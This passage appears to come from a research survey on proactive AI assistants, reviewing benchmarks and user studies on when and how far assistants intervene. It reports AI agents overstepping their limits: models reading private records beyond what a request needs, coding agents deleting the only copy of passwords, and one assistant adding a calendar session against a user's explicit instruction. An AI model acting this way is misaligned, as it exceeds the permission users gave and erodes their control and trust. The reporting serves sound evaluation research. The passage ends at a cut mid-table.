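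### How much weight the verdicts can bear

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote HALO's scenarios to a fixed design, so the 61.2% describes failures on this test and not in everyday use.

Each response also has only one verdict, so there is no way to measure how often annotators would have disagreed, and people often disagree about timing. Using the same annotator for every model within a scenario makes the ranking fairer, because a strict annotator is equally strict with all of them, but it doesn't make the measure of how acceptable the help was more reliable. The 20 annotators also had broadly similar backgrounds and were judging help for invented people. Someone who hates interruptions might reject many of the reminders they accepted.

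The annotators' verdicts were hard to predict. Pei and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,600 of the responses and tested it on the other 400, where it predicted acceptance or rejection correctly 56% of the time. Annotators accepted 55% of all responses, so a program that always predicted acceptance would have done about as well if the 400 had the same acceptance rate. Either the model was too weak or the verdicts depend heavily on individual taste. A second verdict on even a few hundred responses would help settle which.

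The test also treats every decision as if it were the assistant's first. The software resets the apps each time, so if a model sends the same early reminder at both judged points in a scenario, each reminder is judged separately. A real user would probably find the second more annoying than the first. HALO therefore likely underestimates the harm of premature help, at least for assistants that repeat themselves.

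### Exceeding a request

Assistants can also go too far when the user has asked for something. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models read more private data than a request calls for. The benchmark covers eight areas, including banking, healthcare and email. Each area has six tools, which are functions that each fetch one kind of record, such as an account balance or a list of prescriptions.

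For each request, annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy its literal words. The main measure, the Scope Inflation Ratio, is

number of tools called / number of tools in the smallest sufficient set

If a user asks only for a balance, a model that fetches the balance, the recent transactions and the card details scores 3. A score of 1 doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model could call one wrong tool instead of the right one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of necessary tools that the model called.

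All seven models exceeded the literal request on average, with ratios from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. That is about 0.7 extra calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio partly because it did less, calling only 80% of the necessary tools.

The wording of the request mattered most. Each task had a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all with the same reference set of tools. Models kept almost perfectly to precise requests, but called 2.7 times as many tools as the reference set contained when requests were vague.

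Some of that excess is debatable. For "Give me an update on my finances", the reference set contains only the current account balance. Many people would expect such an update to include their savings too, but a model that fetches the savings balance exceeds the benchmark's scope. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing between what the words literally require, what the user would prefer and what an organisation's rules allow. They also asked people to judge 340 of the extra calls as if the request were their own.

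| Wording of the request | Extra calls judged unwanted | Extra calls judged wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 93.3% | 0% |
| Moderate | 79.0% | 7.6% |
| Vague | 63.9% | 15.6% |
| All | 71.2% | 11.8% |

The judges were neutral about the rest. Even for vague requests, they did not want most of the extra data access, so the problem is real, but comparing against the strict reference set overstates it.

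Giving the models an exact list of permitted tools lowered the average ratio to 0.96, and they still called 95% of the necessary tools. But when the list included tools the request didn't require, the models used those too, roughly in proportion to their number. If a user permits extra tools for convenience, the models may therefore access more data than the user intended.

OverAct's tools only read data. Coding assistants, which can also change and delete it, show the same tendency. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder, in which three of four assistants deleted an old file that held the only copy of some passwords. On a set of such tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement. A test that states the permissions in the prompt therefore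 measures whether the assistant follows a stated limit, which is easier than working out an unstated one.

*SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 harmless coding runs. That figure is probably higher than the ordinary rate, because the software kept choosing scenarios that had most often caused overreach.

### Acting without a request

A request helps set the limits of a task by authorising what the user asked for and usually some leeway in how to do it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, models should fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". When the user has asked for nothing, there is no request from which to derive the smallest sufficient set of tools, so that set is empty and OverAct's ratio would mean dividing by zero. Permission then has to come from somewhere else, such as a standing instruction or a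 note in the user's files.

| | Within the user's permission | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for stove fuel | Buys one canister | Buys a canister and a new stove |
| The user asked for nothing | Reminds them, or buys fuel under a standing order to restock supplies | Buys fuel despite the note about spending |

Whether an action is excessive doesn't depend only on whether the user made a request. The new stove also counts as a proactive decision under the survey definition used earlier, because the assistant added a goal that wasn't in the request. Exceeding a request and acting without one therefore overlap, but an evaluator has different evidence to check the action against in each case.

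HALO classes looking things up as observation, and its results favour models that do a lot of it, whereas OverAct counts every unnecessary look at private data as excess. An assistant that searches widely will probably write better reminders, but it may also read a medical record to improve a message about camping. Neither benchmark measures both the benefit and the intrusion, so their scores can't show how much reading is worthwhile.

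In their survey, Tang and colleagues argue that permission should be a fixed limit rather than another factor to weigh against the benefit. Their model first removes every action that the user hasn't authorised or whose chance of causing severe harm is above a set level. It then compares the value of speaking and staying silent only among the remaining actions. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the camper wants the fuel, and that buying it would save them half an hour. A calculation of expected benefit would probably favour the purchase. Under the fixed limit, the note about spending rules out the purchase however confident the assistant is, but the assistant may still ask.

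This requires a record of what the user has permitted. Tang and colleagues suggest that each entry name the object, purpose, action and expiry date, such as buying stove fuel for this trip by Friday. They also separate reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to other people and irreversible commitments. HALO's levels are coarser, since moving a calendar entry and paying a bill both count as executing, though the calendar change is far easier for the user to undo.

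A benchmark that scored only violations of permission would give a perfect score to an assistant that never acted. Models also err by doing too little. In the simulations in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, they made no valid attempt at the task in 77% of the cases where the user had already delegated it to them.

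## Why models intervene too often and what reduces it

In most tests so far, models more often do too much than too little. In HALO, 61.2% of the rejected responses offered help that came too early, went too far or both. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines this tendency in a tutoring game, and its results help separate the possible causes.

### A teacher with one chance to interrupt

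The INT-BENCH benchmark has 1,500 problems, 500 each in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays the student. It first works through each problem alone, and the researchers record its written reasoning and whether its answer is right. Another model, which has the correct solution, then plays the teacher and reads the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it either waits for the next one or sends the only message it is allowed for that problem. The student then continues from that point with the message in view.

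The benchmark's labels for whether the student needs help are unusually reliable because the student's result without help is already recorded. The student failed 57% of the problems alone.

The four teacher models intervened in 90% of episodes across the three subjects, after reading 18% of the reasoning on average. The published rates imply that they interrupted about 98% of attempts that would have failed and about 78% of those that would have succeeded.

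The models differed most in mathematics, where the student solved 70% of the problems alone.

| Teacher (mathematics) | Intervened | Intervened when the student would have succeeded | Share of the reasoning read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 95% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 74% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% | 13% | 46% |

Gemini 3 Flash read nearly half of the reasoning before it intervened and still caught about 94% of the failing attempts, so language models can do this task without interrupting everyone. Gemini was less selective in code debugging, where it interrupted 74% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

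In one brain teaser, a ladder of words leads from BEETROOT to YOURSELF, and the hidden advice is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 intervened early, when the student had written only that the sequence "starts with" the first six letters of BEETROOT. It explained that the first word sounds like "be true to" and the last one stays "yourself". A human teacher read a long stretch of mistaken reasoning about the same puzzle before telling the student to say the phrase out loud.

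### How people behaved with the same reasoning

Teo and colleagues recruited 50 people to play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Each person did six. Half of the people read the reasoning piece by piece, as the models did, and the table compares these 25 people with the models on the same brain teasers.

| | People | Models | Always interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervened | 74% | 94% | 100% |
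| Share of the reasoning read first | 74% | 24% | – |
| Intervened when the student would have failed (calculated) | 83% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Intervened when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% | 100% |
| Timing accuracy (calculated) | 79% | 85% | 80% |

People interrupted half as many successful attempts as the models did, but they also did not interrupt one in six of the failing ones. Because the student failed 24 of the 30 puzzles, the models had higher timing accuracy, and a program that always interrupted would have been as accurate as the people. Any argument for the people's restraint has to rest on the harm of interrupting and the effect of help on learning, which timing accuracy doesn't measure.

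Fifty characters is too little to read before commenting, but the set-up may explain part of the difference in timing between people and models. People could still comment after reading all of the reasoning, while the models' last chance came before the final piece. The models also did not know how long the reasoning would be, so if they waited, they risked losing the chance to send their only message. Finally, people had to type their messages, which gave them a reason to hold back that the models didn't have.

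The models' messages also gave away more than the people's. When GPT-5.2 sorted the messages by how much they revealed, 14% of the models' messages gave the full solution, compared with 5% of the people's. Another 45% of the models' messages and 30% of the people's came close to revealing it. People sometimes just told the student that an approach was wrong or that the reasoning so far was sound, but the models never did either.

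### What the interruptions achieved

Of the models' interventions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. When a model interrupted an attempt that would have succeeded, the result was a wrong answer roughly one time in seven.

Some of these changes were probably not caused by the message. The student's output varies from run to run, so restarting it halfway would change some answers anyway. The experiment had no control condition that restarted the student at the same point without a message.

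In code debugging, the student's net gain was 24 percentage points when it had to answer immediately after the message, and 17 when it could continue reasoning. This is probably because the messages often contained the answer, so further reasoning could only lead the student away from it.

Teo and colleagues also tested whether the help carried over to 300 new problems that required the same skills. When the student's prompt included the earlier problem and the teacher's message, its accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in code and +4 in brain teasers. With the earlier problem alone, the changes were −1, −3 and +3. None of these differences is reliable. The results suggest that the messages contained little the student could reuse, but they are weak evidence about human learning, because the student model doesn't learn anything and only has the text of the earlier episode in its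 prompt.

Judging when to step in should be harder from an activity log than from a reasoning trace, because the student writes down what it is thinking, while an assistant watching a screen has to guess what the user is thinking. The student also has a teacher whose job is to help, and someone working on a spreadsheet doesn't.

### Uncertainty about how the user will fare

In a separate condition, Teo and colleagues gave the teacher the whole trace, the student's answer and whether it was judged correct before asking whether and where to intervene. The models then intervened in 54% of episodes instead of 90%, and in fewer than 3% of the episodes in which the student would have succeeded. So the models rarely interrupt when they are shown that the student doesn't need help.

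Uncertainty probably doesn't explain why models intervene too often. The verdict leaves the teacher with little uncertainty, and a teacher that is still unsure can wait, since reading another 50 characters takes almost no effort. People waited when they faced the same uncertainty.

Uncertainty probably explains why the wrong students get interrupted, but further tests on code debugging suggest that it does not explain why GPT-5.2 intervenes so early. When Teo and colleagues revealed the student's reasoning in pieces of 300 characters, or one sentence at a time, GPT-5.2 still intervened after the first piece. It did the same with three other student models, including GPT-5.2 itself. A teacher weighing evidence of trouble would have waited longer with a stronger student.

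Knowing the outcome also didn't make people behave like the models. The 25 people who had read everything first still commented on 40% of the successful attempts. In a third of those cases they praised or confirmed the answer, and in others they pointed out a faulty step that hadn't affected the result. They evidently didn't equate needing help with getting the answer wrong.

### Training that rewards answering

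Developers train chatbots largely on exchanges in which someone asks for something and expects a reply, so a model may treat any text it receives as a request. This plausibly explains why models intervene too often, but it is conjecture, because none of these studies compares a model before and after such training.

The evidence about training specifically for proactive help is better. Liu and colleagues, who built the graph network that decides when to offer help, found that 88% of the training labels they derived from ProactiveBench call for an offer, while only about 24% of the test events require one. The fine-tuned Qwen2 model that offered help at nearly every test event was trained on this unbalanced data. However, the published scores imply that it already did so at about 99% of events before the training, so the labels didn't cause the excessive offers, though they didn't reduce them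 either.

Rebalancing the labels isn't enough either. Liu and colleagues trained their network with each positive example weighted 0.15 times as much as a negative one, so that the two classes counted about equally. The network still classified about 81% of test events as times to offer help.

Models may also intervene too often because they aren't capable enough to recognise when they shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. One task in each pair contains a reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail or two documents that contradict each other. A model passes only if it carries out the sound task and declines or asks about the flawed one. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't exceed 25%.

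The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs of sound and flawed tasks. On average, models got 80.6% of the sound tasks right and 59.1% of the flawed ones. Within a model, success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. So more capable models aren't necessarily better at holding back, and the differences between developers suggest that training choices matter.

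Some tasks had flaws that came to light only while the model was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the model had already received the warning sign in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. Several models cancelled a flight before they dealt with contradictory instructions for rebooking it.

In all these tasks, the user had asked for something. An assistant that volunteers help has even less reason to act when in doubt, but AgentAbstain doesn't test whether models take that into account.

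### Prompts that presuppose help

INT-BENCH's main prompt tells the model to act as an expert teacher whose goal is to teach the student effectively and efficiently. It gives the model the solution and asks after each piece of reasoning whether to intervene. Most people in that role would feel some pressure to say something.

The role assigned in the prompt seems to matter little, at least for GPT-5.2. In two alternative prompts for code debugging, Teo and colleagues described the model as watching a user instead of as an expert teacher. GPT-5.2 still intervened every time. Both prompts kept the solution and the repeated question, so either could still be part of the cause.

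Prompting a model to be proactive doesn't always make it intervene too often. Xie and colleagues did so in tests on streams of text from work and daily life, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at only 38.9% of the moments when help was due, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 18.8%. Prompts may well contribute to over-intervention, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as the main cause.

### Metrics that reward recall

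A model that constantly offers help can earn a high F1 score, so a developer who selects models by F1 may choose one that intervenes too often. A metric can change a model's behaviour only if someone uses it to train or select the model, as in ProActor, where training on the benchmark's own timing scores made faulty triggers more common. There is no comparable evidence for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2, and their developers probably didn't choose them for their scores on proactive benchmarks, so the idea that metrics cause over-intervention in those models is conjecture. It is much clearer that F1 has made over-intervention hard to see.

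### Telling the model to hold back

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to intervene less, but this had little effect in tests by Teo and colleagues. They tried two alternative prompts. One added "Only intervene if truly necessary." The other said that the aim was for the student to reason independently and that the model should intervene only when absolutely necessary. With either prompt, GPT-5.2 intervened in 100% of episodes, after about 50 characters, as it had with the original prompt. When it had the whole trace and the verdict, the alternative prompts lowered its intervention rate from 53% to 49% and 51%.

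This test covered one model and one subject, but Lu and colleagues had also found in 2024 that most of the models they tested often offered unneeded help, even when instructed to offer only essential help.

A prompt that changes the steps a model follows may work better than one that tells it to intervene less. In PROEVENT, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 made far fewer false detections when it first had to reason about whether a response was necessary. INT-BENCH's prompts instead require a yes or no, followed by the message, and forbid any explanation. Nobody has tested whether GPT-5.2 would wait longer if it first had to write down what had gone wrong.

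### Feedback on a draft

Lu and colleagues tried a stronger remedy, in which the assistant drafts an offer and the reward model that imitates their annotators judges it. The assistant then keeps the offer, changes it or stays silent. With this feedback, the share of GPT-4o's offers that the reward model rejected fell from 51.85% to 44.74%, but recall also fell, from 98.11% to 56.76%.

Those two figures make the remedy look worse than it was, because the number of offers also fell. The table gives approximate shares of all test events, calculated from the published scores.

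| | Accepted offers | Rejected offers | Missed needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 49% | 1% |
| GPT-4o with feedback | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with feedback | 26% | 15% | 21% |

Feedback more than halved the number of unwelcome offers from GPT-4o, but it also removed about two fifths of the welcome ones. Per 100 events, the user would get 27 fewer unwelcome offers and 19 fewer welcome ones, which is a net gain only if the harm of an unwelcome offer is more than about two thirds of the benefit of a welcome one. With GPT-4o-mini, the user would get 49 fewer unwelcome offers and 9 fewer welcome ones, so the harm only has to exceed about a fifth of the benefit. For example, if a welcome offer saves four minutes and an unwelcome one wastes one minute, feedback leaves the user better off with GPT-4o-mini and worse off with GPT-4o.

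F1 gives the same ranking here, but partly for the wrong reason. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 64.6% to 56.0% even though its timing accuracy rose from 49.8% to 57.6%.

The same reward model gave the feedback and graded the result, so the evaluation favours the remedy. A deployed assistant would not have its user's verdict in advance, and a reward model that wrongly predicted rejection would suppress offers the user wanted.

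Any filter reduces unwelcome offers if it blocks enough offers overall. When Liu and colleagues made their timing network stricter, it eventually removed so many useful suggestions that F1 fell. A fair test therefore compares systems at the same recall. Fu and colleagues report that in such a comparison PRISM, their system with a cost-based threshold, produced fewer false alarms than its baselines.

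### Several suggestions at once

When the assistant could make up to three suggestions, and the set counted as accepted if any one of them was, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 64.6% to 77.7% and GPT-4o-mini's from 52.2% to 78.8%. GPT-4o-mini's single suggestions were accepted 35% of the time. If each of three suggestions independently had that chance, at least one would be accepted 73% of the time, compared with the observed 65%. More attempts could therefore explain the whole improvement, without any better understanding of the user.

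Offering three choices can still be useful, because a user can quickly scan a short list and pick the right item, but it doesn't make the assistant intervene less often. The reward model's feedback had reduced how often GPT-4o offered help when it gave single suggestions. When Lu and colleagues combined that feedback with three suggestions, GPT-4o went back to offering help at about 94% of events, and its recall returned to 100%.

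### Learning what one person wants

A threshold that suits one user will annoy another, so an assistant could learn each user's preferences instead. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, had GPT-4.1 invent a week of activities for each of 1,000 simulated people and react to an assistant's proposals. They sorted the reactions into five kinds of preference:

- when interruptions are welcome
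- which areas of life matter most
- how much the assistant may do alone
- how it should phrase things
- how it should adapt to different surroundings

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 of these examples.

The study measured timing accuracy by what the simulated user would accept. Accuracy rose from 0.140 for the untrained model to 0.393 after training on good responses alone, and to 0.817 when the training also covered the kinds of preference involved.

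The untrained model's 14% accuracy makes the gain from training look larger than it is. On a yes-or-no question, reversing all its answers would raise its accuracy to 86%, which is better than the trained model's. The untrained model probably gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, or failed to answer in the required format. A single score also can't show whether training removed unwelcome interruptions or made the assistant speak up when help was wanted.

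Xuan and colleagues next adapted the trained model to individual users. One method, activation steering, doesn't change the model's weights. When a user rejects a response and describes what they wanted instead, the software computes the difference between the model's internal activity on the two texts, then adds it to the model's activity when generating later responses. This raised the timing score to 0.875, but the improvement over the shared model wasn't statistically significant. Retraining the model on each user's choices raised the score to 0.896. Adding five relevant past interactions to the prompt barely improved timing and lowered the simulated users' ratings of the assistant from 0.92 to about 0.72 out of 1.

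These scores depend heavily on which model simulates the user. The assistant scored 0.875 with GPT-4.1, which also generated the training data, but 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama-3.1-70B. Much of what the assistant learned must therefore be specific to GPT-4.1's simulated users.

The evidence from real people is encouraging but limited. In a study by Xuan and colleagues, 34 participants compared pairs of responses to everyday situations and preferred the personalised one in 62% of comparisons. The responses were personalised to invented people, not to the participants, so this mostly shows that the trained assistant behaved more sensibly in general. In a further test, each participant had ten interactions with an assistant. Those whose assistant adapted to their feedback gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than those whose assistant did not. Some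 described fewer interruptions during focused work. Xuan and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive because each group had only about 11 people.

### When frequent offers are right

Frequent intervention isn't always a mistake. If an unneeded warning wastes one minute and a needed one saves ten hours of lost work, the assistant should speak whenever the chance that a warning is needed exceeds about 0.2%, even though almost all warnings given near that threshold will be unneeded. INT-BENCH's brain teasers are a milder case. The student failed 86% of them alone, so if correct answers had been the only goal, a teacher that always interrupted would have been close to ideal. Pei and colleagues compared two pairs of models, and in one pair the model that intervened more often was the better one.

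Models can also speak without giving the warning a user needs. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) tests two voice models that can listen and talk at the same time. After a cue that signalled a hazard, the testers left ten seconds of silence for a reply. One model, Moshi, spoke in 48% of trials and the other, PPlex, in all of them, but only 4% of Moshi's replies and 7% of PPlex's warned about the hazard. Lowering PPlex's threshold for speaking would not have helped, because it already spoke in every trial.

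However, at a threshold of 0.2%, a user could receive hundreds of false alarms for each real one, and would probably stop reading them long before a real one arrived. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had repeated bad experiences with an assistant ignored its suggestions or switched off its proactive features. An assistant that warns readily about hazards therefore needs to stay quiet about almost everything else, which requires a separate threshold for each kind of need.

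## Trials with simulated and real users

Most of the scores so far come from log replay, which tests a model on recorded activity that its interventions cannot change. Replay therefore can't measure how many false alarms a person would tolerate before ignoring the assistant. Suppose a model in the earlier spreadsheet example offers the right formula at 10:02, eight minutes before the user asks a chatbot. We can't tell whether the user would have accepted it, and the log continues as if the model had offered nothing. At 10:10 the model is tested again, on a request the user would never have made if the formula had worked.

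Replay also treats every offer as if it were the first, a weakness HALO shares. Suppose each unwelcome offer makes a user 10% less likely to look at the next one. After ten unwelcome offers, the user is only 35% as likely to look at the eleventh as at the first, but replay still gives the eleventh full credit if it matches the label.

Replaying activity logs is still the way to compare many models at identical moments that takes the fewest resources. But to find out what an offer leads to, researchers need a user who can respond, and they have tried using both language models and people.

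### A simulated phone user

In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, a language model plays the user of a simulated phone. Its benchmark, PARE-Bench, has 143 scenarios in nine apps, including email, calendar and shopping. Each app has a fixed set of screens, and the simulated user can do only what the current screen allows. To send an email, the user must open a new message, add the recipient, write the text and press send, while the assistant can do this with one command. The assistant also receives the full text of each new email, but the user first gets only a shortened notification.

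Each turn works as follows:

1. The user takes one step towards a goal described in its prompt, such as putting a meeting with Alice in the calendar.
2. The assistant receives a record of that step and any new notifications. It can look things up but not change anything.
3. The assistant either waits or proposes a task.
4. At its next turn, the user accepts the proposal, rejects it or carries on using the phone.
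5. If the user accepts, the assistant carries out the task.

A run lasts at most ten turns. The software then checks whether the user's goal has been met. The table shows the main results, with GPT-5-mini simulating the user.

| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
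| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Claude met as many goals as Gemini with a third fewer proposals. The simulated user accepted nearly two thirds of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen often failed to carry them out. A test of the proposals alone would not have detected these failures. Even the best assistants were unreliable. Over four runs of each scenario, Claude succeeded at least once in 60.8% of scenarios but all four times in only 18.2%.

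The simulated user sometimes responded to a proposal by gathering information. For example, if an assistant proposed a meeting based on an email the user had not opened, the user might read the email before deciding. The paper treats this as a sign that the proposal came too early. It happened with 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of Gemma's. In most of these cases the run ended before the user decided, so nobody knows whether waiting would have helped.

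Ten turns are also too few to test user fatigue. At these rates, Claude makes at most about 1.3 proposals per run and GPT-5 at most about 2.8, so no simulated user receives an eleventh proposal.

### How much depends on the simulator

The paper repeated part of the test with other models simulating the user. The table shows the share of proposals each one accepted in the same 50 scenarios.

| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
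|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 49.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 32.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% | 23.9% | 76.4% |

When Qwen is the assistant, its acceptance rate ranges from 24% to 76% depending only on which model plays the user, so an acceptance rate from a simulation means little on its own.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* concludes that the ranking of assistants stays the same with all three simulators. This is roughly true of acceptance, where Claude always comes first, but not of the share of goals met. On that measure, Gemini came third of four when GPT-5-mini simulated the user, tied for first when Claude did, and came first when Qwen did. A developer choosing an assistant by the share of goals met could make a different choice depending on the simulator.

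The timing scores of Xuan and colleagues' personalised assistant also depended heavily on the simulator. One reason to doubt all such simulators is that the simulated user's goal is written into the prompt. Real people may have only a vague goal, or may learn from the offer of help that they have a problem. Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated users don't get tired, have moods or differ in how readily they trust an assistant.

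### A simulated week

Proactivity-Gym, the benchmark in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, has ten scenarios that each last seven to ten simulated days, and later events depend on what the user and the assistant did earlier. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how far they let the assistant go with each task. For example, one may want it to book a flight, while another wants to approve the booking first.

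The test's task score covers the quality of the work and whether the assistant noticed unstated needs. The timing score covers both when the assistant does the work and when it mentions it. For example, if a researcher is using all the available computing power for an experiment at 9 p.m., the assistant should wait until later that night to run its own extra experiments. A third score measures how often the assistant takes exactly as much initiative as the individual user wants.

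Claude Opus 5 had the highest average task score, 65.1 out of 100. It got the timing of its help right in 51.7% of cases and the extent right in 52.4%. The other models all scored below 20% on timing and between 39% and 51% on extent. Assistants with higher task scores were only slightly better at timing and extent, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34 respectively.

Two language models also judged how much each simulated user would trust the assistant. Their ratings followed the quality of the work much more closely, with a correlation of 0.70. They rated Claude Opus 5 above 4.5 out of 5 for being understandable and competent, although it went too far or not far enough nearly half the time. This is partly because competence and reliability are two of the five aspects of trust that the judges rate. Still, a developer who relied on these judges could easily overlook an assistant that exceeds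 its permission.

### How people judge the same kinds of mistakes

The paper also reports a study in which 30 students and professionals judged written scenarios, most adapted from the benchmark. In one, a language student tells the assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. On day 2 the assistant asks first. On day 4 it adds a session without asking and tells the student afterward. The session is useful and doesn't clash with anything.

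Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant stopped respecting the user's wishes, but rose by only 1.27 points when it started respecting them again. In scenarios with one lapse in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the assistant's last action as appropriate. One participant wrote that after a wrong action an assistant "has to consistently behave well for a long time".

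This is some of the best evidence that one intervention changes how people receive the next. But the participants read about a week in a single sitting, and no one had changed their own calendars. The lapse also broke an explicit instruction, so the result may not apply to an ordinary unneeded reminder. The language-model judges rated different material from the participants, so the study doesn't directly measure how much their ratings differ from people's.

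When asked about timing, participants said they would accept correct help that competed with their current work only 26.7% of the time, but would accept help prepared while they were away 97.8% of the time, even if they had to correct it the next morning. When help needed just ten minutes of review and caused no conflict, 64.4% still preferred to get it later. If people behave as they answered, an assistant could often avoid having to find a good moment to interrupt by doing the work overnight.

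### Suggestions based on people's own recordings

Yang and colleagues evaluated the ProAgent system with the 20 people who had recorded their days for the project, whose average age was 24. These participants rated suggestions about their own lives that ProAgent and other systems had generated from recordings made with the prototype.

More than 85% of participants agreed that ProAgent's timing was appropriate, 75% found the help useful, and 75% said that it was not intrusive, with the other 25% neutral. 85% were positive about using such a system in daily life. These ratings are encouraging, but the participants were judging interruptions they had not experienced themselves, and 90% had never used a proactive assistant before.

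The participants' comments are probably more informative than the percentages. They liked getting concrete facts, such as when the next train would arrive or whether a product was cheaper elsewhere. They disliked systems that asked whether they needed help, and many found the question itself an unnecessary interruption. Some wanted price comparisons only for expensive goods, and to others the comparisons felt like advertising. They also complained about messages that were too long or disappeared too quickly.

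The study also exposed a weakness of labels made from recordings. Some participants had not marked that they wanted a reminder to stop sitting at a given moment, but accepted the reminder once they saw it. In replay, that reminder would count as a false detection.

### A week with writing partners

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a study by Google DeepMind and Cornell University, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor that offered proactive help, which they used for a week. Participants created their own "partners", such as one that suggests evidence for weak claims, and described when each should step in.

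The editor checked for an opportunity to help when the writer paused for five seconds, finished a sentence or selected some text. A language model then selected the relevant partners, if any. Each appeared as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. Clicking the tag opened a suggestion, and the writer could then ask the partner to write or revise the passage.

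Over 66 writing sessions, the partners made 1,100 offers.

| Trigger | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Asked to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| All | 1,100 | 58% | 20% | 22% |

The sessions lasted 17 minutes on average, so the writers received almost one offer a minute. That is nearly eight times the combined rate of email and message alerts that Iqbal and Horvitz recorded at Microsoft. The writers still rated the partners 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness on average, and they became more satisfied over the week.

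The low-key presentation probably explains much of this. Writers could dismiss a tag by doing nothing, and several praised it for staying out of the way. They had also chosen the partners themselves, volunteered for the study and already used AI to write, so other people might be less patient. But the result suggests that a count of offers per hour is of little use unless the researcher also reports what each offer looks like.

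An ignored tag is also weak evidence of a bad suggestion, because the writer hadn't read the suggestion. Pauses were the least successful trigger because, according to participants, a pause could mean they were either stuck or concentrating.

These writers liked suggestions phrased as questions, whereas ProAgent's participants disliked a question that asked only whether they wanted help. A writing partner's question might already contain an idea, such as how the writer could use Rafael Nadal's training drills to support a claim. Even in the writing study, one participant complained that a question about something missing is useless to a person who doesn't know what is missing.

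### Programming assistants in the laboratory

Programming has had more trials than most other kinds of work, partly because software can check the result. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students wrote Python code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants based on GPT-4o. All three raised the share of tests the code passed by 12 to 18 percentage points.

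The gain can't be credited to proactivity alone, because the proactive assistants had access to the student's code and the ordinary chatbot didn't. Some students said they preferred the proactive version for this reason. A fairer comparison would give both assistants the code and let only one of them offer help without being asked.

Two of the three proactive versions waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and 80% and 90% of their users preferred them to the chatbot. The third waited only five seconds, showed up to five suggestions at a time instead of three, and had less guidance about what to suggest. Only 47% of its users preferred it to the chatbot, and many called it distracting or annoying, but the share of tests their code passed was still 12 percentage points higher than with the chatbot.

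In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students each used three assistants based on GPT-4. One answered only when asked, another offered help and edited code on its own initiative, and the third did the same and also showed its cursor and what it was working on. The two proactive versions intervened 398 times, or roughly 40 times an hour. Students used 53% of the interventions and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, in which a student turned to the assistant's work, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it.

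Interventions worked well after a student had run the program or pasted in a block of code. They did not work well after 30 seconds of inactivity, because the students, like the writers, were often thinking. Finishing a block of code was also a poor trigger. The assistant often just acknowledged the work and asked whether the student needed anything else, and students ignored about half of these messages.

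### Programming assistants at work

The trial closest to normal use is a field study by JetBrains, which makes programming software. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers through five days of their usual work. An AI assistant offered to improve the quality of their code at three kinds of moment.

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
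|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished set of changes (a commit) | 155 | 52% | – |
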